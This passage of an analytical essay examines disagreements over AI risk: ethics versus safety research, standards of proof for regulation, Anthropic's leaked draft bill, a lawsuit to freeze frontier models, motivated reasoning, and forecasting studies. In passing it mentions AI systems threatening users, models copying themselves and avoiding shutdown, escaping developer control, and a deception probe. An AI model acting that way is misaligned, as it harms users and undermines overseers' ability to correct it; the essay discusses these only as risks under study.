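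AI has no substitute comparable to those that replaced CFCs. The skill that lets a model find and repair flaws in software also lets it attack software, so a company can't easily sell one ability without the other. Changing course was also cheaper for DuPont, which earned only about 2 percent of its revenue from CFCs, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their models for nearly all of theirs.

The suspicion Amodei and Altman faced when they called for slower development has a precedent, though. Some Europeans suspected that American companies supported limits on CFCs because they had substitutes ready to sell. European governments signed an agreement to limit CFCs anyway, which suggests that people can settle such a dispute without first agreeing about one another's motives.

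### Three camps and their evidence

Researchers who worry about AI fall roughly into two camps. People in "AI ethics" study harms that are already happening, such as discrimination by automated systems, while people in "AI safety" study how models might fail or cause a catastrophe. A third group expects AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption takes decades because organisations and laws change slowly.

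| Camp | Evidence its members tend to use | How they might read a high score on a hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms | Records of harm, checks on systems in use, the experience of people affected | It has little to do with people whom AI is harming now |
| Catastrophic risk | Capability tests, staged scenarios, models' internal workings | It is an early warning |
| Normal technology | The history of earlier inventions, figures on adoption and productivity | It matters once attackers use the skill and defenders fail to adapt |

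These readings are compatible, and all three camps could accept the score. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the ethics camp's main complaint about the safety camp, that unlikely future disasters draw money, talent and attention away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. In the paper's summary, safety researchers treat the problem as one of control and ethics researchers as one of justice. A more accurate hacking test would not help anyone choose between these two views.

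AI ethics and AI safety researchers rarely argue with each other in their academic papers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety. An AI model scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined ideas from both. About 95 percent did little of either. Of the other 163, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack. The researchers checked 272 of the scores themselves, but they revised some of their own judgements after reading the model's reasons, which makes the check less independent.

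As expected, only the ethics papers discussed injustice, facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal automated decisions, and only the safety papers discussed backdoor attacks and catastrophic risk. Some ethics papers argued that fears of losing control assume abilities that real systems often lack. That argument has become harder to make since the attack on Hugging Face.

Catastrophic risk is a smaller part of safety research than either camp's reputation suggests. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers and found that only 28 (1.3 percent) addressed it. None of the papers named Black communities, and 37 percent described no harm at all. Their abstracts mostly described what a model does, such as producing a forbidden answer, but not who might suffer from it.

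Researchers' training seems to affect which evidence they find useful. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked researchers to rate methods for investigating several AI risks. Those who study technology in its social setting preferred methods that involve people, such as trying out a remedy with users, but this preference was weaker for future risks and less serious ones. The survey found no significant split over quantitative and qualitative methods. These results support a mild version of Sarewitz's claim about disciplines, in which training influences people's choice of evidence but doesn't determine it.

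Both camps also question what AI evaluations can establish. In the 163 papers that engaged with the other field or combined ideas from both, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the most common theme was that safety claims must be justified before they count as evidence. It appeared in about 75 percent of the ethics papers and 76 percent of the safety papers. These figures probably overstate the doubt, because an AI model assigned the themes without an independent human check, and the theme seems to include papers that simply recommend evaluations. Still, there are clear examples from both camps. One ethics paper argued that many benchmarks never define what they claim to measure, and another that tests of a model cannot measure its effect on people. In the safety literature, Levinstein and Herrmann found that a probe for truth may be detecting something else. Better-designed tests could answer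 the first and third complaints, but measuring a model's effect on people requires a different kind of study.

When researchers ask experts about many risks at once, the concerns of the different camps appear together. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025, over three rounds in which participants could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. With practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10 percent, including inequality and unemployment as well as weapons and cyberattacks. But a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion or grave damage to something like democracy, so two experts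 who both answered 20 percent may have been imagining very different events.

### Do they disagree about values or about the future?

If Sarewitz is right, we should expect technical arguments about AI to conceal a conflict of values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found less conflict over values than he might have expected. They used AI models to break down guests' arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast into claims about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then used the models to compare optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and look for the root of each conflict.

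In the debate over whether AI threatens human existence, 40 percent of the root conflicts concerned causes, 26 percent forecasts, 19 percent current facts, and 11 percent values. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks that a system that keeps modifying itself cannot be controlled forever and that the first serious failure may leave no chance to recover. In the debate over jobs, forecasts alone made up nearly half of the root conflicts.

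The speakers in the study were guests on one podcast that favours technical subjects, and the AI models had to infer more than 40 percent of their value claims because the speakers didn't state them. The study also concerned whether AI is dangerous, while Sarewitz was writing about what governments should do, where differences over values are more likely to appear.

Factual disagreements about the future can also be hard to resolve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and specialists with opposing views discussed their reasons at length. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent, and neither moved much towards the other. They also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that might change their minds, but expected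 one of the best of these to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Koçak and colleagues worry that disagreements of this kind could harden into conflicts of identity while people wait for the evidence.

Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where they accounted for about a third of the conflicts, though there were too few arguments to be sure the difference was real. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argued that talking to an AI can make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute this, but he thought contact with a real person was better, so a larger trial showing that the app reduced loneliness would give him no reason to change his mind.

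## How much proof should a government need before it acts?

People who agree about the evidence and want the same things can still disagree about whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. The strength they require is their standard of proof. An American jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt before it convicts someone of a crime, but in most civil cases it only has to find a claim more likely true than not. The criminal standard is higher because wrongly imprisoning someone is a worse mistake than wrongly making them pay damages. The results of an AI test can't determine which standard a government should use, so people have to choose one.

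### Poisons and belt buckles

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make the same kind of choice. Evidence never proves a scientific claim completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought that how strong it needs to be should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poisonous ingredient should want much more confidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work.

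Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject claims. They can report how probable a claim is and let other people decide what to do about it. The same test result might justify giving a vaccine to animals but not to children, and the scientist who tested it may not know who will receive it.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 20 percent has accepted that figure as right, and had to decide when the evidence for it was good enough. Testers make such decisions all the time. The developers of the deception probe set its alarm so that 1 percent of harmless conversations would trigger it. A more sensitive alarm would catch more lies but also flag more honest replies, and choosing between missed lies and false alarms isn't a purely technical matter.

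Jeffrey's division of labour is still useful, even if nobody can follow it perfectly. If testers publish their estimates and explain choices like these, officials can apply their own standard of proof. Officials can't do that if testers announce only that a model is "safe", because the testers have already chosen a standard for everyone else.

### When is a risk worth acting on?

Suppose a rule costs C and would prevent a loss of L if some danger is real. If the probability that the danger is real is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. The rule is therefore worth adopting when

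*p × L > C, which is the same as p > C ÷ L*

One official might put the rule's burden, C, at only 1 and the disaster's harm, L, at 100. She should support the rule if the probability of the disaster is above 1 percent. Another official might put C at 20 and L at 40, so his threshold would be 50 percent.

After a new test, both officials raise their estimate of the probability from 5 percent to 20 percent. They agree about the danger, but the first official already supported the rule and the second still opposes it. Anyone who saw only their votes might think that one of them had ignored the test.

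Doubts about how well the rule would work raise both thresholds. If the rule would prevent only half the loss, the first official needs a probability above 2 percent. The second would break even only if he were certain of the danger.

The test may still have changed something. Suppose the second official can pay 1 for an investigation and adopt the rule only if it finds the danger. These are his average costs when he thinks the probability is 20 percent:

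| What he does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| Adopts the rule now | 20 |
| Investigates, with a method that always finds a real danger | 5 |
| Investigates, with a method that finds a real danger 60% of the time | 6.6 |
| Investigates, with a method that finds a real danger 20% of the time | 8.2 |

With the perfect method, he pays 1 for the investigation and has a one in five chance of paying another 20 for the rule. When he thought the probability was 5 percent, the perfect method would only have broken even. So the new test gave him a reason to pay for an investigation, as long as it was a good one. The first official wouldn't investigate, because the rule costs her no more than the investigation would. These figures are for an investigation that raises no false alarms and finishes before any harm occurs, which is a lot to assume about AI.

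### Tobacco, climate change and the demand for more evidence

Calls for "evidence-based AI policy" usually come from people who want strong evidence before a government imposes demanding rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took this position in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced AI models. He said the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kind of regulation until people understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

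*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that setting too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, and that industries have often demanded such a standard to delay regulation. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. A year later, a cancer doctor told Congress to do nothing about tobacco "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". A 1969 internal memo at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson stated the strategy explicitly: "Doubt is our product." In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer used a similar argument about global warming, calling the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

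The tactic works because research never removes all doubt, and a company can pay for studies of the remaining questions for years. Someone who insists on near-certainty is in effect claiming that the rule would do almost as much harm as the disaster, but seldom has to defend that claim. S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco, helped with its campaign before turning against it. He later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

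Casper and colleagues print the tobacco and climate quotations beside one from a 2024 letter about SB 1047, and ask readers to guess which is which. The striking resemblance doesn't show that the letter was wrong, because the evidence against smoking was already strong in 1965, whereas no advanced AI model had caused mass casualties by 2024. The comparison fits 2026 even less well. Tobacco executives denied that their products were dangerous, but the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning about theirs while politicians called the danger a hoax.

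The paper is stronger on where evidence about AI comes from. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company never published a report on why. Some harms are much harder to measure than others, and much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect. The paper's example is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers calling for science- and evidence-based AI policy. The article didn't disclose that five of the 17 had links to for-profit companies. An official who waits for more evidence may therefore be waiting for evidence that nobody with access to it wants to publish.

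### The case for waiting

There is also a good case for waiting that doesn't depend on anyone's commercial interests. If L is large enough, the formula can justify almost any rule. A rule that costs 1,000 is worth adopting at a probability of just over 0.1 percent if the disaster would cost a million, and anyone can justify a stricter rule by imagining a worse disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world gradually, argued in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the probability mean little because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Acting may also risk disaster, because slower development could delay a medical treatment or, as Trump argued, let China take the lead.

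A government that refuses to estimate the probability is still making a decision, because leaving a model unregulated is also a choice. The objection is most convincing against expensive rules justified only by a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

The American government's response to swine flu in 1976 shows how acting early can go wrong. In February a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died from a virus that seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. The government decided to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people had the injection. No pandemic came. For every 100,000 people vaccinated, the vaccine appeared to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, and the government stopped the programme in December.

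Preparing for a pandemic may have been reasonable, given what happened in 1918. But officials decided on production and injection together, when they could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread before giving it to anyone.

Waiting works best when small accidents happen before large ones. Two years after Newsom's veto, the attack on Hugging Face gave legislators new evidence without killing anyone, but they can't count on that happening every time. Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which made nine successful flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. The successes had encouraged people to neglect engineers' warnings.

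### Rules that produce evidence

Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

Casper and colleagues suggest a partial solution. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Limited knowledge can justify postponing a ban, but it is also a reason to adopt rules that would produce more knowledge. The second official's calculations support this, since he had good reason to pay for an investigation long before he had reason to support the rule.

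The paper lists 15 such measures, including registering advanced models, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. States have since added others, as California did with its law SB 53.

Many supporters of evidence-based policy also want more evidence. By 2025, Bommasani and others among them were urging governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about safety, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers. The two camps therefore disagree less about whether to seek evidence than about what governments should do until they have it.

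Companies may still resist a reporting rule if they expect it to lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence is supposed to do. That is a fair answer in principle, but it won't reassure a company that expects politicians to misuse the information. Such a company will judge the reporting rule partly by the stricter rules it expects to follow.

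Bommasani and others also proposed that people agree in advance what evidence would trigger which response. Those who disagree about whether a danger will ever appear could still agree on what to do if it did. The two officials would have trouble agreeing on a trigger, because one would want it at 1 percent and the other at 50. But they might find it easier to compromise before either knew which side the next test would help.

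### What Anthropic's draft would require

The bill that Politico published on 16 October was an attempt to write a standard of proof into law. Anthropic had asked Congress in June to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). The draft it then circulated made that authority hard to use. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains, the government could block a model only if three conditions held:

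- The risk was both foreseeable and imminent.
- It involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so the government would have had to persuade a judge that something far worse was about to happen before it could block the models behind the attack.

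Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how much a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public (C in the formula). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available (L).

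The draft does set a minimum for L, but it doesn't require less proof as the possible loss grows. Suppose blocking a model for a few weeks would cost $100 million. Under the formula, a court should block the model if a $1 billion loss is more than 10 percent likely, or if a $100 billion loss is more than 0.1 percent likely. The draft requires the risk to be imminent in both cases.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the general approach in remarks reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that somebody has to guard against its abuse. He compared the procedure with emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. He also accepted that the burden of proof should not be so heavy that the government could never use the power in a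 real emergency. He thought it was probably time to reconsider the draft's damage thresholds, which came from California law.

Anthropic had some reason to worry about abuse, since the government had already temporarily banned one of its models. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, took that worry seriously but thought Cimino's comparison failed, because a mistake about advanced AI might be impossible to undo, while a mistake about a workplace hazard does limited damage. He wanted the government to block a model first and argue in court afterwards. A judge could still correct a false alarm, but some releases would be wrongly blocked.

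Critics mostly compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Within days, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its draft that would override state laws and said it was open to discussing the burden of proof. In November, Anthropic's chief executive published a broader outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its five principles include testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models.

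### Company warnings as courtroom evidence

Hashim notes that the leaked draft would also have stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. On 12 November, four weeks after the leak, four nonprofit groups asked a state court in San Francisco for an even broader order, which would stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

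The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July attack, then covers other incidents, including access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also cites the companies' warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported on 13 November that no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had filed a response.

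In an ordinary civil trial, the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies had more likely than not broken the law, but not necessarily that a catastrophe was more likely than not. If they asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued, a California judge would weigh their chance of winning against the harm that each side would suffer in the meantime. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. This test is closer to the C ÷ L calculation than Anthropic's draft is, although the order the plaintiffs want would also be extremely costly.

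American courts generally let one side use the other side's own statements against it, so the executives' warnings could be strong evidence that the companies knew of a danger. They are much weaker evidence of how large that danger is, because a forecast isn't more accurate just because a chief executive made it, and the judge would still need to know what it was based on. The defendants could point out that the warnings were conditional. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the risks depend heavily on how people build and govern AI, that careful choices could make them very small, and that stopping development was neither feasible nor desirable.

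Trump's allies had dismissed similar warnings as a commercial ploy, while the plaintiffs treat them almost as a confession. Either response gives executives a reason to say less. Lawyers already advise companies to be careful about recording dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later show the documents to a jury. Casper and colleagues point this out and recommend making such records compulsory, so that a company can't protect itself by never writing the danger down.

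## Do people judge evidence by which side it helps?

Trump's allies and the nonprofits suing the AI companies each interpret the executives' warnings in the way that suits them. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, studied whether people do the same with scientific evidence, and concluded that being good with numbers can make this tendency stronger. Other researchers have had trouble replicating part of that finding. Some also argue that much of what looks like bias is how sensible people behave when they start with different beliefs or trust different sources.

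### Science literacy and climate change

A common explanation for public disputes about risk is that most people don't understand the science. If so, people who know more science should be closer to the scientists' view and to one another. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested this in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, using a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. They also answered true-or-false science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and solved word problems that measured numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers.

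The researchers grouped people by their values rather than by party. "Hierarchical individualists", who respect established authority and dislike interference with business, rated the risk at 3.15 on average. "Egalitarian communitarians", who want more equality and more collective action, rated it at 7.4.

The gap between the groups was widest among the people who understood science best. Egalitarian communitarians with higher scores were slightly more worried (a correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), while hierarchical individualists with higher scores were slightly less worried (−0.12). The gap over nuclear power was also widest among the people with the highest scores.

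These correlations are tiny. A correlation of −0.12 means that the scores accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in hierarchical individualists' concern. A survey also can't show that learning science makes people disagree more, since people who follow politics closely may learn both more science and more of their own side's arguments.

Kahan and his colleagues explained the pattern by what people gain or lose from their opinions. One person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can lose that person friends. Colleagues might avoid an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change, or an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Each of them is better off agreeing with the people around them, although society suffers if everyone does this. Someone with more scientific skill would be better at finding reasons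 to agree.

### Skin cream and handguns

To test that explanation, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, ran an experiment with 1,111 American adults. Some of them saw these results from an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

About 75 percent of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't, so the cream seems to do harm. But most people notice that 223 is the biggest number and conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the percentages made the cream look helpful.

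The remaining participants saw the same numbers in a table about gun control. The rows separated cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns from cities that had not, and the columns separated cities where crime had fallen from cities where it had risen. Again, the headings were swapped for some participants.

Overall, 59 percent of participants gave the wrong answer. When the problem was about skin cream, more numerate people did better whatever their politics, and 75 percent of the most numerate tenth got it right. When it was about gun control, only 57 percent of the most numerate tenth did. Numeracy helped liberal Democrats when the correct answer was that the gun ban reduced crime, but hardly helped them when the correct answer was that crime rose. Conservative Republicans showed the reverse pattern.

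Kahan and colleagues then estimated how much more often people got the right answer when it suited their politics. The gap was 25 percentage points among less numerate people and 45 among highly numerate ones. The researchers thought highly numerate people had accepted the obvious answer when they liked it and done the harder calculation only when they didn't.

They also thought this kind of reasoning was rare, because few factual questions become signs of group loyalty. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. So the experiment suggests how people could judge evidence on AI risk if the subject became as partisan as gun control, but it doesn't show that this has happened.

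### Doubts about the numeracy effect

The 20-point difference between 25 and 45 points could plausibly have been anything from 4 to 36 points. Only about a tenth of the sample scored seven or more out of nine on the numeracy test. If they were spread evenly, about 14 people from each political side saw each version of the table.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. An experiment with 504 Australian adults extended the effect to data about climate change. But Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people favoured answers they liked, but did not find that numerate people did so more. When participants had to consider competing interpretations of the data before choosing, the numerate ones were more likely than others to pick a correct answer they disliked. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical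 ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that politics affects how people read data, but much less certain that numerate people are more biased than others.

More fundamentally, the experiment can't easily distinguish what people want to be true from what they expect to be true. A Republican who has read for years that gun bans increase crime may check a table more carefully if it suggests the opposite. Scientists do the same with surprising results, as physicists did when Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves several times a day. Checking only surprising results can lead to mistakes, but people may do it without being motivated by loyalty to a group.

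In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) tried to separate political bias from Bayesian updating. They asked Americans how likely they thought various political claims were, gave them imperfect but informative evidence, and asked again. They then compared each person's new belief with the one Bayes' rule recommends given the old belief. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the recommended answer, and there was little sign that they skewed their beliefs towards their own politics more than other people did.

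James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that people who disagree about climate change may sincerely want the right answer but differ over which sources are credible. To an observer, this can look exactly like reasoning in bad faith.

### How two careful people can end up far apart

Suppose Nora and Sam both think there is a 20 percent chance that a new AI model is dangerous. An evaluator then reports that it is. Nora thinks this evaluator reports danger 90 percent of the time when a model is dangerous and 10 percent when it is not. Sam thinks the evaluator is an alarmist who reports danger 95 percent of the time when a model is dangerous and 90 percent when it is not.

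If 20 out of 100 such models are dangerous, Nora expects the evaluator to raise the alarm about 18 of the dangerous models and 8 of the safe ones. Since 18 of those 26 alarms would be real, an alarm should raise her belief in the danger to about 69 percent. Sam expects alarms about 19 dangerous models and 72 safe ones. Only 19 of those 91 alarms would be real, so an alarm should raise his belief to about 21 percent.

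Nora and Sam agreed before the report and both reasoned correctly, yet they are now 48 points apart. If a second, independent evaluator whom each trusts as much as the first also reports danger, Nora will be about 95 percent sure and Sam about 22 percent.

Sam rates the evaluator's ability to spot real danger slightly higher than Nora does, but he ignores the report because he thinks the evaluator would have reported much the same about a safe model. Discrediting a source in this way cancels its finding without disputing any measurements, and even partly discrediting it weakens the finding. If Nora came to believe that the evaluator raised false alarms about 30 percent of safe models instead of 10 percent, the report would raise her estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous to only 43 percent.

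This is why September's argument about motives mattered so much. People would learn almost nothing from AI companies' warnings if they came to believe the companies would warn of a catastrophe whether or not one was likely, as the "hoax" campaign suggested.

But if the evaluator Sam considers an alarmist declared the model safe, his belief in the danger should fall from 20 percent to about 11 percent. Critics find a source most persuasive when its findings go against the bias they suspect.

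The arithmetic also doesn't show that Sam is right to distrust the evaluator. He might have based his 90 percent on the evaluator's record, or he might have chosen it because he disliked the report. One way to tell would be to ask him for the figure before he knows the result.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants stayed far apart even though they had plenty of time and made an effort to understand each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the discussions and what might have changed the participants' minds.

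The 11 sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of these 11. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the work, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued online and held regular one-to-one calls in which each person had to summarise the other's position.

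At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. Little of that small convergence came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

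The participants also considered which events before 2030 would change their minds. The most promising question for bringing the two sides together was about an evaluation. It asked whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude that leading models could find ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. These are the median answers:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
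|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators will report this by the end of 2030 | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.1% | 22.8% |

The sceptics were open to evidence, since such a report would make them ten times as worried, but they would still put the risk at only 1 percent. The concerned group's median would not rise, partly because some of its members thought that catching these abilities in time would be a good sign. Most of the expected convergence came from the possibility that evaluators would find nothing and the concerned group would become slightly less worried.

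Otherwise, the two sides wanted different evidence. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see harm or dangerous behaviour in the real world. If AI killed people in two separate incidents, the second worse than the first, their median estimate would rise to 1.3 percent. The concerned group cared more about progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A theoretical solution that experts accepted would lower its median from 25 percent to 2, but wouldn't change the median sceptic's estimate.

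The participants had the same problem as Nora and Sam, even though they were being paid to take each other seriously. Of the events that could happen by 2030, each group would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusted. These were other superforecasters for the sceptics and five well-known alignment researchers for the concerned group. If at least three of the five researchers halved their own estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6 percent, while the sceptics' would not change.

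People might interpret even a plain "yes" differently. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a worried person who hears that an AI resisted being shut down might picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture behaviour that only technically met the definition.

Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed can't represent the public, or even experts in general. Most of the question rankings were also too uncertain to rely on.

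### What forecasters have learned since

Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters from a larger tournament that the institute ran in 2022, and some of that tournament's questions have since been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and specialists underestimated AI. On four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists 24.6 percent. Superforecasters had also put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and AI reached that standard in July 2025.

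People's accuracy on the short-term questions that have been answered had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk. The people who were right about the short term therefore didn't share a view of the long term that everyone else could follow.

Superforecasters have moved closer to the experts on some other questions. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked a large panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is 8 and the rise of humans is 10. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by about half.

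The superforecasters are now more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 70 percent among superforecasters, 62 percent among experts and 35 percent among the public. These panels are not the original 22 people, and the results don't settle the argument about extinction. They do suggest that informed people can reach similar views on AI risk when the question is fairly concrete and events keep providing evidence.

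### How partisan is AI risk?

In 2023 the institute's 22 participants also estimated the chance that AI would become a party issue by 2030. It would count as one if one party's voters were at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority, as Democrats were with the environment in 2020. The median estimate in both groups was 20 percent.

Both Republicans and Democrats still worry about AI in general. In July 2026, a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats thought AI posed at least some risk to society. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats in an earlier survey were more concerned than excited. In previous years, Republicans had been more worried than Democrats.

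Trump's "hoax" posts in September did not obviously change this. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll published on 8 October in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and the concern was bipartisan. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, Trump's main argument against limits. Few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, though 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling it. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), from the end of September, found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

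The gap is wider on questions about extinction. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end the human race. By 2026 the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives, at 44 percent. Liberals and conservatives don't match the parties exactly, but the change is what one would expect early on if the most frightening claims about AI were becoming associated with one side.

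Overall feelings about AI also differ by party. Fox News' *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026) reported an April poll in which 53 percent of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 61 percent of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. The poll doesn't measure disagreement about risk, because a Republican can like the technology and still want strict safety rules.

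Few voters care enough about AI for it to decide their vote. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Loosely held opinions may be easier for evidence to change, but they may also be easier for party leaders to change.

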